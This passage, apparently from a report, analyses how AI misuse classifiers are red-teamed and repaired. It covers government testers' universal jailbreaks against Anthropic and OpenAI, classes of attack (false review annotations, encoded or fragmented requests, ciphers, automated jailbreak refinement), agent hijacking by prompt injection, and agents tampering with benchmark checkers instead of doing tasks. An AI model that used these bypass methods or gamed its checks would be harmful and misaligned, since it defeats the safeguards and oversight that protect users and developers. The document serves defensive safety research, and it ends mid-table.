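A bounty could not have found this gap, because bounty hunters attack the route Anthropic gives them, where the classifiers are switched on. Spending more hours on that route doesn't test any other route. If a share *u* of traffic bypasses a classifier whose miss rate is *m*, the system misses *u* + (1 − *u*)*m* of harmful items, assuming they are spread evenly across routes. With a 5% miss rate and a 1% bypass, that is about 6%. But attackers don't spread evenly, and the miss rate is 100% for anyone who finds a route without classifiers.

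In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors looking for more access had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers running. Anthropic cut off this access the day it learned of it. It has since said that the eleven-month gap suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low in February to low.

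A test of the deployed system would therefore start with a list of every route to the model, including those for contractors, staff and exempt customers. Testers would use each route to send a harmless message that the classifier is built to block, then check that it was blocked and that reviewers received a record of the block. They would repeat this after every software change. An alarm based on flag counts would also help, provided it doesn't depend on the same setting that turned off the classifiers. At the 0.05% rate Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic, 133 million exchanges should have produced around 66,000 flags. Contractors' traffic may differ from ordinary traffic, but a busy platform that reports no flags for eleven months should set off the alarm.

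## Government testers and misuse safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart CAISI, access to their misuse safeguards, including some prototypes. This access was much deeper than that of bounty hunters, who usually attack a system from the outside, as a user would. The arrangement is voluntary. The main public accounts of the work are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which the companies published on the same day in September.

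### What the testers had access to

Anthropic gave the testers early versions of its constitutional classifiers, the text filters that the bounty hunters attacked. It also gave them models with every level of protection from none to full, documents describing the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and real-time classifier scores.

OpenAI gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitors, the reasoning a monitor generates before its verdict. When the testers needed it, OpenAI switched off individual layers of protection and its system for banning accounts.

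With an unprotected model, testers can develop an attack in stages, starting with no defences and adapting it as they add each layer. They can also grade the guarded model's answers against the unprotected model's full answer. Switching off layers helps because when the main model refuses, testers may not learn that the monitor behind it would have missed the attack.

Testers who can see a classifier's scores can tell whether they are getting closer to bypassing it. Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores 0.8 or more, and three successive versions of an attack score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.84. An ordinary user would learn only that all three failed, while a tester with the scores would see that the revisions are working and could continue in the same direction. A monitor's chain of thought can be even more useful, since it may show which part of the attack led to its detection.

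Anthropic argues that its documents helped testers concentrate on promising areas instead of searching blindly. But testers who start from the developers' list of known weaknesses may also adopt the developers' idea of what an attack looks like.

UK AISI attacked OpenAI's prototypes in repeated rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The two teams met about once a week from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August. Anthropic was in daily contact with the government testers during critical phases.

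### Anthropic's five classes of weakness

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and found further weaknesses afterwards. Anthropic describes five classes of weakness as examples, without saying which institute found which.

| Weakness | How the attack worked | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| False annotations | Text falsely claimed that a person had already reviewed the content | Patched the weakness |
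| Encoded conversations | A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that standard detection missed them | Restructured the safeguard architecture |
| Ciphers and swapped characters | The attacker disguised harmful requests | Improved the detection of disguised content |
| Fragmentation | The attacker split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces within a wider context | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
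| Automated refinement | Software improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

Only the encoded conversations led Anthropic to change its architecture. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this to the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic says it wanted to address the whole class of weakness instead of one exploit. Its September account doesn't describe the new design, but the result may be its exchange classifier, which judges a question and its answer together and deals with similar disguises.

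The false annotations worked because the classifier accepted a claim in the text it was judging. A narrow patch would make it ignore claims of human review, but an attacker could then try a different false claim. A more general fix would supply such information only through a channel that users can't write to. Claude Code does this when it runs `git status` itself and reports the result to the auto mode classifier. Anthropic doesn't say how general its patch was.

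Anthropic says its improved detection now recognises disguised content "regardless of encoding method". That is a broad claim, because people can keep inventing codes, and Anthropic published no test results to support it. A convincing test would use whole families of codes that the developers hadn't seen. Anthropic's 2026 paper on the exchange classifier still describes disguised answers as a recurring weakness of separate input and output filters, which suggests that better detection alone hadn't stopped this class of attack.

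If software can turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one, a repair that leaves the weak one working gives attackers a starting point. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic had meanwhile shifted its bounty rewards from partial successes to universal jailbreaks, which gives participants less reason to report weak ones.

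### OpenAI's biology safeguards

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse and also built two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the content is dangerous.

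OpenAI published its own test results in the product's system card, a document that describes a model's testing and safeguards. The fast classifier missed 4.0% of biology-related content. On a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version, the reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. The main model by itself gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of hard prompts written by expert red-teamers.

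If the layers failed independently, unsafe answers would reach the user for about 2.4% of such prompts, or 0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838). This figure is rough because OpenAI tested each layer on different material. It also understates the risk from determined attackers, who look for a method that beats every layer at once. Such a method makes the failures coincide, so the rates can't be multiplied. UK AISI's job was to find universal jailbreaks of this kind.

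UK AISI first tested an earlier OpenAI model, o3, with an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before release and planned to return the updated system to UK AISI for further testing.

By September the count stood at more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, covering both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A report isn't necessarily one attack, so the two counts aren't comparable, and the seven attacks may be among the reports. OpenAI made several kinds of change in response:

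- engineering fixes to the product
- fixes to the way it implements policy enforcement
- focused training to improve certain aspects of its classifiers.

OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to each, but it says it corrected a set of configuration weaknesses that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier wouldn't fix a route that bypasses it. Anthropic's contractor platforms had the same problem.

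OpenAI improved its monitors using the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, then tested the improved monitors on those same jailbreaks. The repeated rounds of testing are better evidence of robustness, because UK AISI could attack each new version and adapt to the latest fix.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full system became substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. This wording implies that the testers could still find such attacks. OpenAI's account doesn't give the time needed for each attack in each round, which would have been a measure of the improvement.

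Other outside testers had less access to ChatGPT agent. Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety used a pre-release version of the web interface and made 179 submissions, including 25 examples of excessive refusal. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. For each of these, OpenAI either patched the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing and found three vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the defences but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure.

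Finding seven universal attacks is a more serious result than either of these. This fits the claim that deep access helps but doesn't prove it, since the groups also differed in skill, time and the versions they attacked.

### Software bugs in ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. They could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

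According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought other security measures made the bugs useless. It then combined the bugs with agent hijacking, in which an attacker diverts an agent from its task, usually by prompt injection. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

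These bugs shouldn't be counted in a classifier's miss rate. When engineers correct a software bug, they can often confirm that the faulty path is gone. A classifier has no single faulty line to correct, and retraining it changes how it classifies many inputs at once, only a sample of which testers can check. The one-day repair is therefore weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could make a classifier resist a new kind of jailbreak.

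The attack also shows why testers should examine software bugs and prompt injection together. A team might have dismissed the bugs if it had looked only at the software, or underestimated what a hijacked agent could do if it had looked only at prompt injection.

### What an ordinary attacker faces

OpenAI points out that UK AISI could find failures much more easily than a malicious user, who can't read the monitor's reasoning and risks losing the account after repeated flags. OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through it. All the active testers were queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the testers tried to avoid detection or how many harmless users the same process would catch.

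How much bans protect depends on what a blocked attacker can do next. OpenAI argued in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the attacker's effort would grow exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak.

Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges and each gets past the safeguards with probability 0.9. If a single block ends the attempt, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of attempts succeed. If the attacker can retry after each block, the attack takes about 56 tries (50 ÷ 0.9). Longer attacks therefore become exponentially harder only if a block leads to a ban or otherwise makes the attacker start over. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection by raising the chance of success on every exchange.

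Attackers can also get around bans by opening several accounts, a tactic that OpenAI includes in its threat analysis. They may also be able to develop an attack on a different model, as UK AISI did when it found attacks on o3 that later worked on ChatGPT agent. UK AISI set off its many flags while developing its attacks, so someone who receives a finished jailbreak might set off far fewer.

Deep access probably makes a team much faster than it would be as an ordinary user. But a small team working for a few months can't try everything that thousands of people will try after release. For both reasons, its results are a poor estimate of how often ordinary attacks succeed.

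### Six hours against GPT-5.5

UK AISI later tested OpenAI's cyber safeguards as well. In April 2026, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak obtained forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent.

GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards used the same two layers of monitoring as ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards. The jailbreak matters more because the model is capable. In separate tests, UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours, and noted that the simulation lacked many defences found in real networks.

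OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards but gives no details. UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured.

OpenAI also reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns. The claim covers only attacks from those campaigns, so it doesn't establish that the final configuration blocks UK AISI's jailbreak or new ones like it.

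A proper check would have rerun the original jailbreak, then given the testers enough time to adapt it. If the repair did nothing and the testers found new universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one every six hours, they would still have about a 37% chance of finding none in a second six-hour session. The session would have to last about 18 hours to reduce that chance to 5%. Even an 18-hour test would be generous to the developer, because one success after six hours gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, and the testers would start with experience from the first attack.

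The six hours are hard to compare with the 30 hours it took to find the only high-risk vulnerability in the production system during Anthropic's bounty. The bounty concerned different harms, attackers and questions, and OpenAI doesn't say how much inside information UK AISI had when it attacked GPT-5.5. Raconteur reports that both companies have objected that the British and American institutes don't share standard testing methods. Common rules on access, target questions and the definition of success would make such times easier to compare.

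OpenAI reported that the biology safeguards did better in tests by other experts. Sustained jailbreaking could make GPT-5.5 itself produce forbidden biological content, but the reasoning monitor identified the most important jailbreaks. The final configuration blocked every severe jailbreak that the experts found and OpenAI verified.

### The next round, on GPT-5.6

For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI changed the safeguard architecture instead of patching one jailbreak. It added activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity while it writes, much as Anthropic's linear probe does. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check decides whether to block the answer.

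Penligent, a security vendor, reports from the same system card that UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Its summary doesn't make clear whether the new layer was on in those tests, so it doesn't show how much the layer helps. A successful jailbreak had also become more dangerous, because GPT-5.6 Sol completed the 32-step network attack in seven of ten attempts, versus two of ten for GPT-5.5 in the same round of tests.

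GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at refusing dangerous biology requests. It gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the prompts in OpenAI's most severe category, up from 4.2%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. These figures exclude the effect of the monitors, which now have slightly more unsafe answers to catch. OpenAI has also begun testing its safeguards on tasks related to new kinds of biological threat, after sharing the scenarios with selected outsiders. In early results, the safeguards missed 6.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used.

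### What confidentiality hides

The institutes let the companies describe the 2025 findings. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers had in-depth access and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same. Readers therefore rely on two companies with products to sell to choose the examples and describe the repairs, just as they rely on Anthropic for the figures from Apollo Research's pilot.

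The companies have good reasons to keep the attacks secret, but without giving away a method they could publish the number of attacks in each round, the hours each took, and the false-alarm rate before and after a repair. They could also say which version the testers last attacked. OpenAI's few sentences about GPT-5.5 include the time the jailbreak took and the failure to verify the repair, and neither would help an attacker much.

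The institutes can also publish results that combine several companies, as UK AISI did in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), UK AISI found that safeguards had improved, but that every system it tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass and that the level of protection varied between companies. Readers can't tell from combined results like these whether a particular repair held.

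UK AISI says its work with the companies is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers secure their systems. Confidential reports can serve both purposes. A hospital or bank deciding whether to rely on a model finds them much less useful, because it can't tell which weaknesses testers have confirmed as fixed and which only the developer considers fixed.

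## Two published experiments with human attackers

Two research groups published experiments, one in 2019 and the other in 2022, with most of the details that the companies withhold, including the attacks themselves. Anyone can download the data and check the results. The classifiers were much weaker than today's and screened for insults and fictional injuries rather than weapons or stolen passwords. Both groups ran a find-fix-verify loop in which the fix was retraining.

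### Three rounds against a filter for offensive messages

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) borrowed its method from contests in writing secure software. The team, most of whom worked at Facebook, started with a classifier trained on Wikipedia editors' comments, about a tenth of which were offensive.

They then asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. They saw the classifier's verdict after every try, so they could adapt their attacks.

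Each round produced 1,000 successful messages. The researchers trained the classifier on 800 of these, used 100 for tuning and kept 100 for testing. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest repaired one to count as successful. For every offensive message, the researchers added nine harmless ones from a collection of small talk between strangers.

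They also collected 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who had no classifier to beat, and trained a second series of classifiers on those messages. This comparison shows whether training on attacks improves a classifier more than training on the same number of ordinary examples. The table gives miss rates, calculated from the share of offensive messages each classifier caught.

| Test messages | Original | Trained on ordinary messages | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
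|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 18.5% | 18.0% | 15.7% | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 42.0% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| Attacks from round 1 | 100% | 42% | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Attacks from round 2 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 43% | 41% |
| Attacks from round 3 | 100% | 92% | 78% | 100% | 50% |

The 100% entries result from the experiment's design, because a message entered a round's collection only if the classifiers under attack had missed it. Training on ordinary messages gave little protection against later attacks. The classifier trained that way missed 92 of the 100 test messages from round 3. Training on attacks, including others from round 3, reduced the misses to 50, which is a large improvement but still half of the held-out attacks.

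Some of the gain came from blocking more messages. The published figures imply that the original classifier blocked 37 of the 2,700 harmless test messages (1.4%) and the final one blocked 82 (3.0%). The classifier trained on ordinary messages blocked only 26. The false-alarm rate on the Wikipedia comments also more than doubled over the three rounds. Dinan and colleagues didn't compare the classifiers at equal false-alarm rates, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones more accurately and how much came from blocking more of both.

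Another weakness is that the harmless messages all came from polite small talk, while the offensive ones came from people trying to beat a filter. A classifier could partly tell the two apart by style, the kind of shortcut that Fomin measured in collections of malicious prompts. It might then raise more false alarms in conversations that are heated but harmless.

### How the attackers adapted

The attackers largely stopped swearing. Obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages, but in 2.6% of the successful attacks in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and 9.8% of the round 3 attacks. Annotators who compared 100 ordinary messages with 100 round 1 attacks, without knowing which was which, found figurative language in 11% of the ordinary messages and 19% of the attacks. Understanding the attacks also more often required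 knowledge of the world, such as which foods many cultures find repellent. So a classifier trained on the ordinary messages that Dinan and colleagues collected was mostly learning from kinds of insults that attackers had already stopped using.

For adaptive attacks on a repaired classifier, the best evidence is the log of everything the workers tried.

| Round | Workers' average score (out of 5) | Messages that passed the original | Messages that passed the latest repair | Messages that passed both |
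|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | – | 74.3% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 75.8% | 31.7% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 83.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |

Attackers needed about 1.3 messages per success in round 1, 3.2 in round 2 and 5.5 in round 3. The increase came from the repairs rather than from weaker attacks, since the original classifier would have passed 83% of the messages in round 3. Apollo Research's re-test of auto mode couldn't measure this effect.

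The log also shows how well held-out tests predicted the miss rate on new attacks. Among messages that got past the original classifier, the classifier after one repair missed 30% of the held-out ones from round 1, but 41% of the ones workers wrote while attacking it in round 2. After two repairs, the corresponding figures were 19% and 22%. The held-out tests somewhat underestimated the miss rate both times, though each used only 100 messages and the second gap is too small to mean much.

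### Conversation history as context

In a fourth round, the workers saw the start of a conversation, wrote the next message, and tried to get it past both the original classifier and the one repaired three times. Neither classifier received the conversation. The workers' average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, and their messages became shorter. In one example, someone mentions that they love to read, and the reply is that reading the menu doesn't count, which is recognizable as an insult only with the earlier message.

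The exact size of the setback is uncertain. According to the paper's log, 77% of the messages in this round passed both classifiers. At that rate, workers with two tries at each point should have averaged about 4.7, not 2.89. By either figure, the attack was much easier than in round 3.

Dinan and colleagues then trained new classifiers on 3,000 messages from this round, split as before, once with the conversations and once without. They scored the classifiers by F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision, the share of a classifier's blocks that are correct, and *R* is recall, the share of offensive messages it catches. A classifier therefore can't score well by blocking everything or almost nothing.

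| Type of classifier | Message alone | Message and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, which averages the words | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT, reading everything as one text | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, with the new message marked off from the conversation | 59.0 | 66.4 |

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, did better when it also saw the conversation, especially when the researchers marked where the new message began. The simplest classifier did worse, because it reduces a text to the average of its words, and in a long conversation the few words that matter barely change that average. Nobody has published such a comparison for auto mode's repair.

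A developer who had tried only fastText would have concluded that context hurts performance. Anthropic's March experiments with extra input may have the same limitation.

The scores are averages of five training runs, and small differences between them mean little. The two versions of BERT had practically the same task when given only the message, yet their scores differ by 2.2 points. The 7.4-point gain from context in the last row is much larger. A score of about 66 could still mean that a classifier missed a third of the offensive messages and that a third of the messages it blocked were inoffensive. The paper doesn't report the two kinds of error separately for this round, so it's unclear whether context mainly reduced misses or false alarms.

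### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a filter that would practically never fail. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and propose a fourth. A classifier rejected any proposal that introduced or worsened an injury, and the model tried again, up to 100 times. Injuries included illness, death and anything else at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The researchers chose injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because people can recognise injuries without special training.

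False alarms do little harm in this setting, because the model can write another sentence. The researchers therefore set a strict threshold, blocking any sentence the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. This blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but people who compared filtered and unfiltered stories liked them almost equally well. A coding agent would be useless if its classifier blocked a quarter of its harmless actions.

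Redwood collected attacks for training in three stages.

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but got a low score, which produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote existing passages with software that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 examples.

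Other contractors checked every passage and judged only about 6,400 to be injurious. The researchers trained one classifier on ordinary stories alone and three more, each with another stage of attacks added to its training data. The attacks replaced some of the ordinary passages, so every classifier had 166,210 training examples and the later ones didn't benefit from more data.

For the final test, contractors attacked all four classifiers over 14 days. Each day the researchers assigned every contractor one of the four without revealing which. This matters because some people are much better at finding failures than others. The contractors also had to get the score below the strict threshold of about 0.2%. When they collected attacks for training, a score below 5% had been enough.

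| | Trained on ordinary stories | Trained on all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on ordinary injurious text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False-alarm rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Training the classifier on attacks doubled the time a contractor needed to defeat it. This can't be because the classifier became stricter, since its false-alarm rate fell slightly.

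Attack training had almost no room to improve results on ordinary text. The classifier trained only on ordinary stories missed two injuries (0.08% of the total) in about 100,000 randomly chosen passages, too few to detect a change. Ziegler and colleagues also estimated how often the whole system would output an injury. The system generates sentences until the classifier accepts one, so a prompt for which the classifier accepts only 5 sentences in 100 still produces an output as often as any other. Each accepted sentence from that prompt therefore has to count 20 times in the estimate. The estimates were 0.003% before attack training and 0.002% after it, with ranges that overlap almost completely.

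The same classifier looks much more reliable in one kind of test than in the other. A failure rate of 0.003% means about one injurious output in 33,000, but a contractor with the software could find a failure in 13 minutes.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the attacks made against each classifier on the other three. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier ones, while the attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. The remaining failures were therefore mostly old weaknesses that training hadn't removed, rather than new ones it had created.

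### Time to find a failure as a measure

Redwood divided the total time contractors spent attacking a classifier by the number of confirmed failures they found. This figure gives a rough idea of how long a successful attack would take, and quick, hopeless attempts distort it less than they distort an attack success rate.

Such times are comparable only if equally capable people attack each version with the same tools. Redwood's random assignment ensured this. The times reported for Anthropic's bounties came from separate campaigns, so differences between them may partly reflect who took part.

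The value of doubling the time it takes to find a failure depends on how much harm one failure does. A contractor using the software for eight hours would find about 37 failures before the training and 18 after it. That reduction is worthwhile if the failures are insults in a chat forum, but the filter is still inadequate if a single failure is a catastrophe. Redwood would have needed about twelve more doublings for the same contractor to take a working year of 2,000 hours to find one failure.

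The average also combines the time needed to discover a weakness with the time needed to exploit it again, which can be only minutes. If attackers share their methods, only one of them has to discover the weakness.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure, because contractors would have taken longer to find clear-cut ones. They could succeed by describing an injury so vaguely that readers barely noticed it. Checkers disagreed about 10.2% of the attacks, compared with 0.4% of ordinary passages. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the checkers, the final test had no "Unsure" option, so they marked many borderline passages as injuries.

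Small trials can give misleading estimates of how much the software speeds up attackers. One contractor attacking a partly trained classifier found a failure every 20 minutes with the software but only one in 3.5 hours without it, which suggested a tenfold speedup. In the larger comparison, attackers were 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast with the software.

### Redwood's correction

Redwood announced the results in May 2022 and corrected its account in September. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of the original blog post had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its aim. The attack training hadn't measurably reduced failures on random text or eliminated flagrant failures. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a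 passage in which a character unmistakably dies, and the classifier scored it 0.10% likely to be injurious.

Redwood also examined the classifier's scores on held-out passages written with the software. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier would have passed more than 99% of them, although most described injuries. It had hardly learned to recognise these attacks as injurious, and it caught some only because the threshold in use was low enough to reject even passages with low scores.

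That finding suggests that search time may have doubled because the classifier became more likely to block text that looks edited to beat a filter, without getting better at detecting injuries. According to dmz, this probably explains much of the gain. Harmless passages edited with the same software would test this, because a classifier that had learned only the look of the attacks would block those too.

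The correction doesn't present the project as proof that training on attacks fails. The classifier was small, and a larger model might have learned more from the same examples. Redwood retrained it only once while collecting attacks with the software, so contractors could keep using the same simple tricks. Redwood had also asked them for examples with the lowest possible scores rather than the clearest injuries, so the classifier trained on few of the failures that mattered most.

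### What each experiment held back

Both groups kept some attacks out of training, but one group's final test resembled the classifier's training data less than the other's did.

| | 2019 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 100 successful messages from each round | Every attack from the final test |
| Attackers | Crowdworkers, possibly the same people in several rounds | Contractors, apparently from the same pool as before |
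| When they wrote the test attacks | Before the repair for the held-out messages, after it for the next round | After all the repairs |
| Kind of attack | The same in rounds 1 to 3, then messages within a conversation | The same as in training, by hand or with the software |

The 2019 held-out messages were new examples of known attacks, written by the same workers in the same week or by people given the same instructions. The later rounds were a better test because attackers could respond to the repaired classifier. Attackers in Redwood's final test could do this too, and all the attacks in that test were new. But neither group reports using attackers who had not helped collect the training data, and people tend to reuse attacks they know have worked.

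Redwood's intermediate classifiers provide some evidence that training on one kind of attack also helps against another. Redwood trained two of them on handwritten attacks, and one of those on the paraphrases as well, but neither on passages edited with the software. Contractors using the software still took longer to beat these two than to beat the classifier trained only on ordinary stories. However, the attack methods were similar, and the attackers' goal was the same.

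In the 2019 experiment, the unfamiliar method was to write messages that were offensive only in the context of the preceding conversation. Three rounds of repair gave much less protection against these messages because the classifier never received that conversation.

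## Experiments on whether fixes carry over to new attacks

External testers can share only the attacks they have found, but attackers can keep varying a known method. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to use a few attacks to build a fix that also covers others.

### From one attack to a thousand

The method has four steps.

1. The developer obtains at least one successful example of a new jailbreak.
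2. A language model summarises the strategy behind the example, then writes new jailbreaks that apply the strategy to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues ran this step 1,000 times for each strategy.
3. The developer mixes these variants with an equal number of harmless prompts and trains an input filter on them.
4. The developer resets the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

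The variants share a strategy but differ in subject, so the filter has to learn something about the strategy to catch them all.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six known strategies, three main models and Llama Guard 2 as the filter. With one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on altered versions kept out of training. For example, the filter trained on requests written in two simple codes and was then tested on a third.

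Much of the improvement came from the variants. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variants. Peng and colleagues also tried a filter made of text patterns that a language model wrote to match the known attacks. It cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold but did much worse on altered ones, probably because it matched the wording of the known attacks.

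The altered attacks still closely resembled attacks in the training data. The experiment didn't test the filter against a strategy absent from training, which researchers could do by leaving out one of the six. The attackers also didn't adapt to the repaired filter, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the method might design an attack to evade it.

The low false-alarm rate also calls for some caution, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. Peng and colleagues think the rate is low partly because the filter learned that collection's style.

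Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak in time. Because the fix comes after the attack, it offers little protection when a single answer is enough to cause harm. External testers help by finding jailbreaks before malicious users do.

Like *Rapid Response*, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers method trains on many generated examples, but it generates them from written rules instead of observed attacks.

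### When training on attacks hurts elsewhere

A fix that helps against similar attacks can make a model worse at other things. The best controlled evidence comes from question answering, where a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to three groups. Two groups wrote questions and earned a bonus for each one that a particular model got wrong. The third wrote questions without trying to fool a model.

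Random assignment matters because people who choose to attack a model may write different questions even when they aren't attacking one. The researchers also gave all three groups the same pool of passages and matched the number of questions per passage in the training sets they compared. The table shows how often one model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions.

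| Training questions | Correct on new questions that fooled BERT | Correct on new ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written with no model to beat | 42.9% | 74.4% |
| Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% |

Training RoBERTa only on successful attacks raised its score by 6.3 points on similar attacks and lowered it by 6.5 points on ordinary questions. The gain carried over to three sets of adversarial questions collected by other researchers, where this model beat the RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions by 6 to 9 points. But on 12 question sets from other domains, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary ones.

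One likely reason is that attackers concentrate on what works. The adversarial questions more often required reasoning about numbers, so a model trained on them saw fewer of other kinds of questions.

Training on a random sample of everything the attackers wrote, including questions the model answered correctly, kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss (middle row). This suggests an easy improvement for external testing, where testers could hand over their failed attempts along with the successful ones. Nobody in these studies tried this with a safety classifier.

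Other evidence is more favourable. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), also on question answering, adversarial training data helped models in new domains and only slightly lowered their performance on standard tests. The paper suggests that more data, or a mixture with ordinary questions, might remove that loss. Kaushik and colleagues tried such a mixture, adding adversarial questions to 23,100 ordinary ones, but found much the same pattern as before.

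This loss isn't inevitable, since the 2019 filter for offensive messages got better at catching ordinary insults after training on attacks. But the randomised study's results are a reason for developers to retest a repaired classifier on ordinary harmful items and unfamiliar domains, because testing on held-out attacks similar to the training ones won't reveal the loss.

### Repairs tested on a stronger attacker

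A developer may find attacks with today's models and then face attackers who have better ones. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested whether fixes still work in that situation. They fixed the automatic checkers that score agents on benchmarks, not safety classifiers. An agent can sometimes fool such a checker by tampering with the test instead of doing the task. They audited 1,968 tasks and found 323 (16%) where this was possible.

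Their loop has three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass the checker without doing the task, a fixer changes the checker to block the trick, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that valid work still passes. If the solver fails, the loop discards the change. The solver serves the same purpose as the harmless items in a find-fix-verify loop.

The hacker and fixer ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. The researchers ran the final test with stronger models that had not been used in the loop.

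| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
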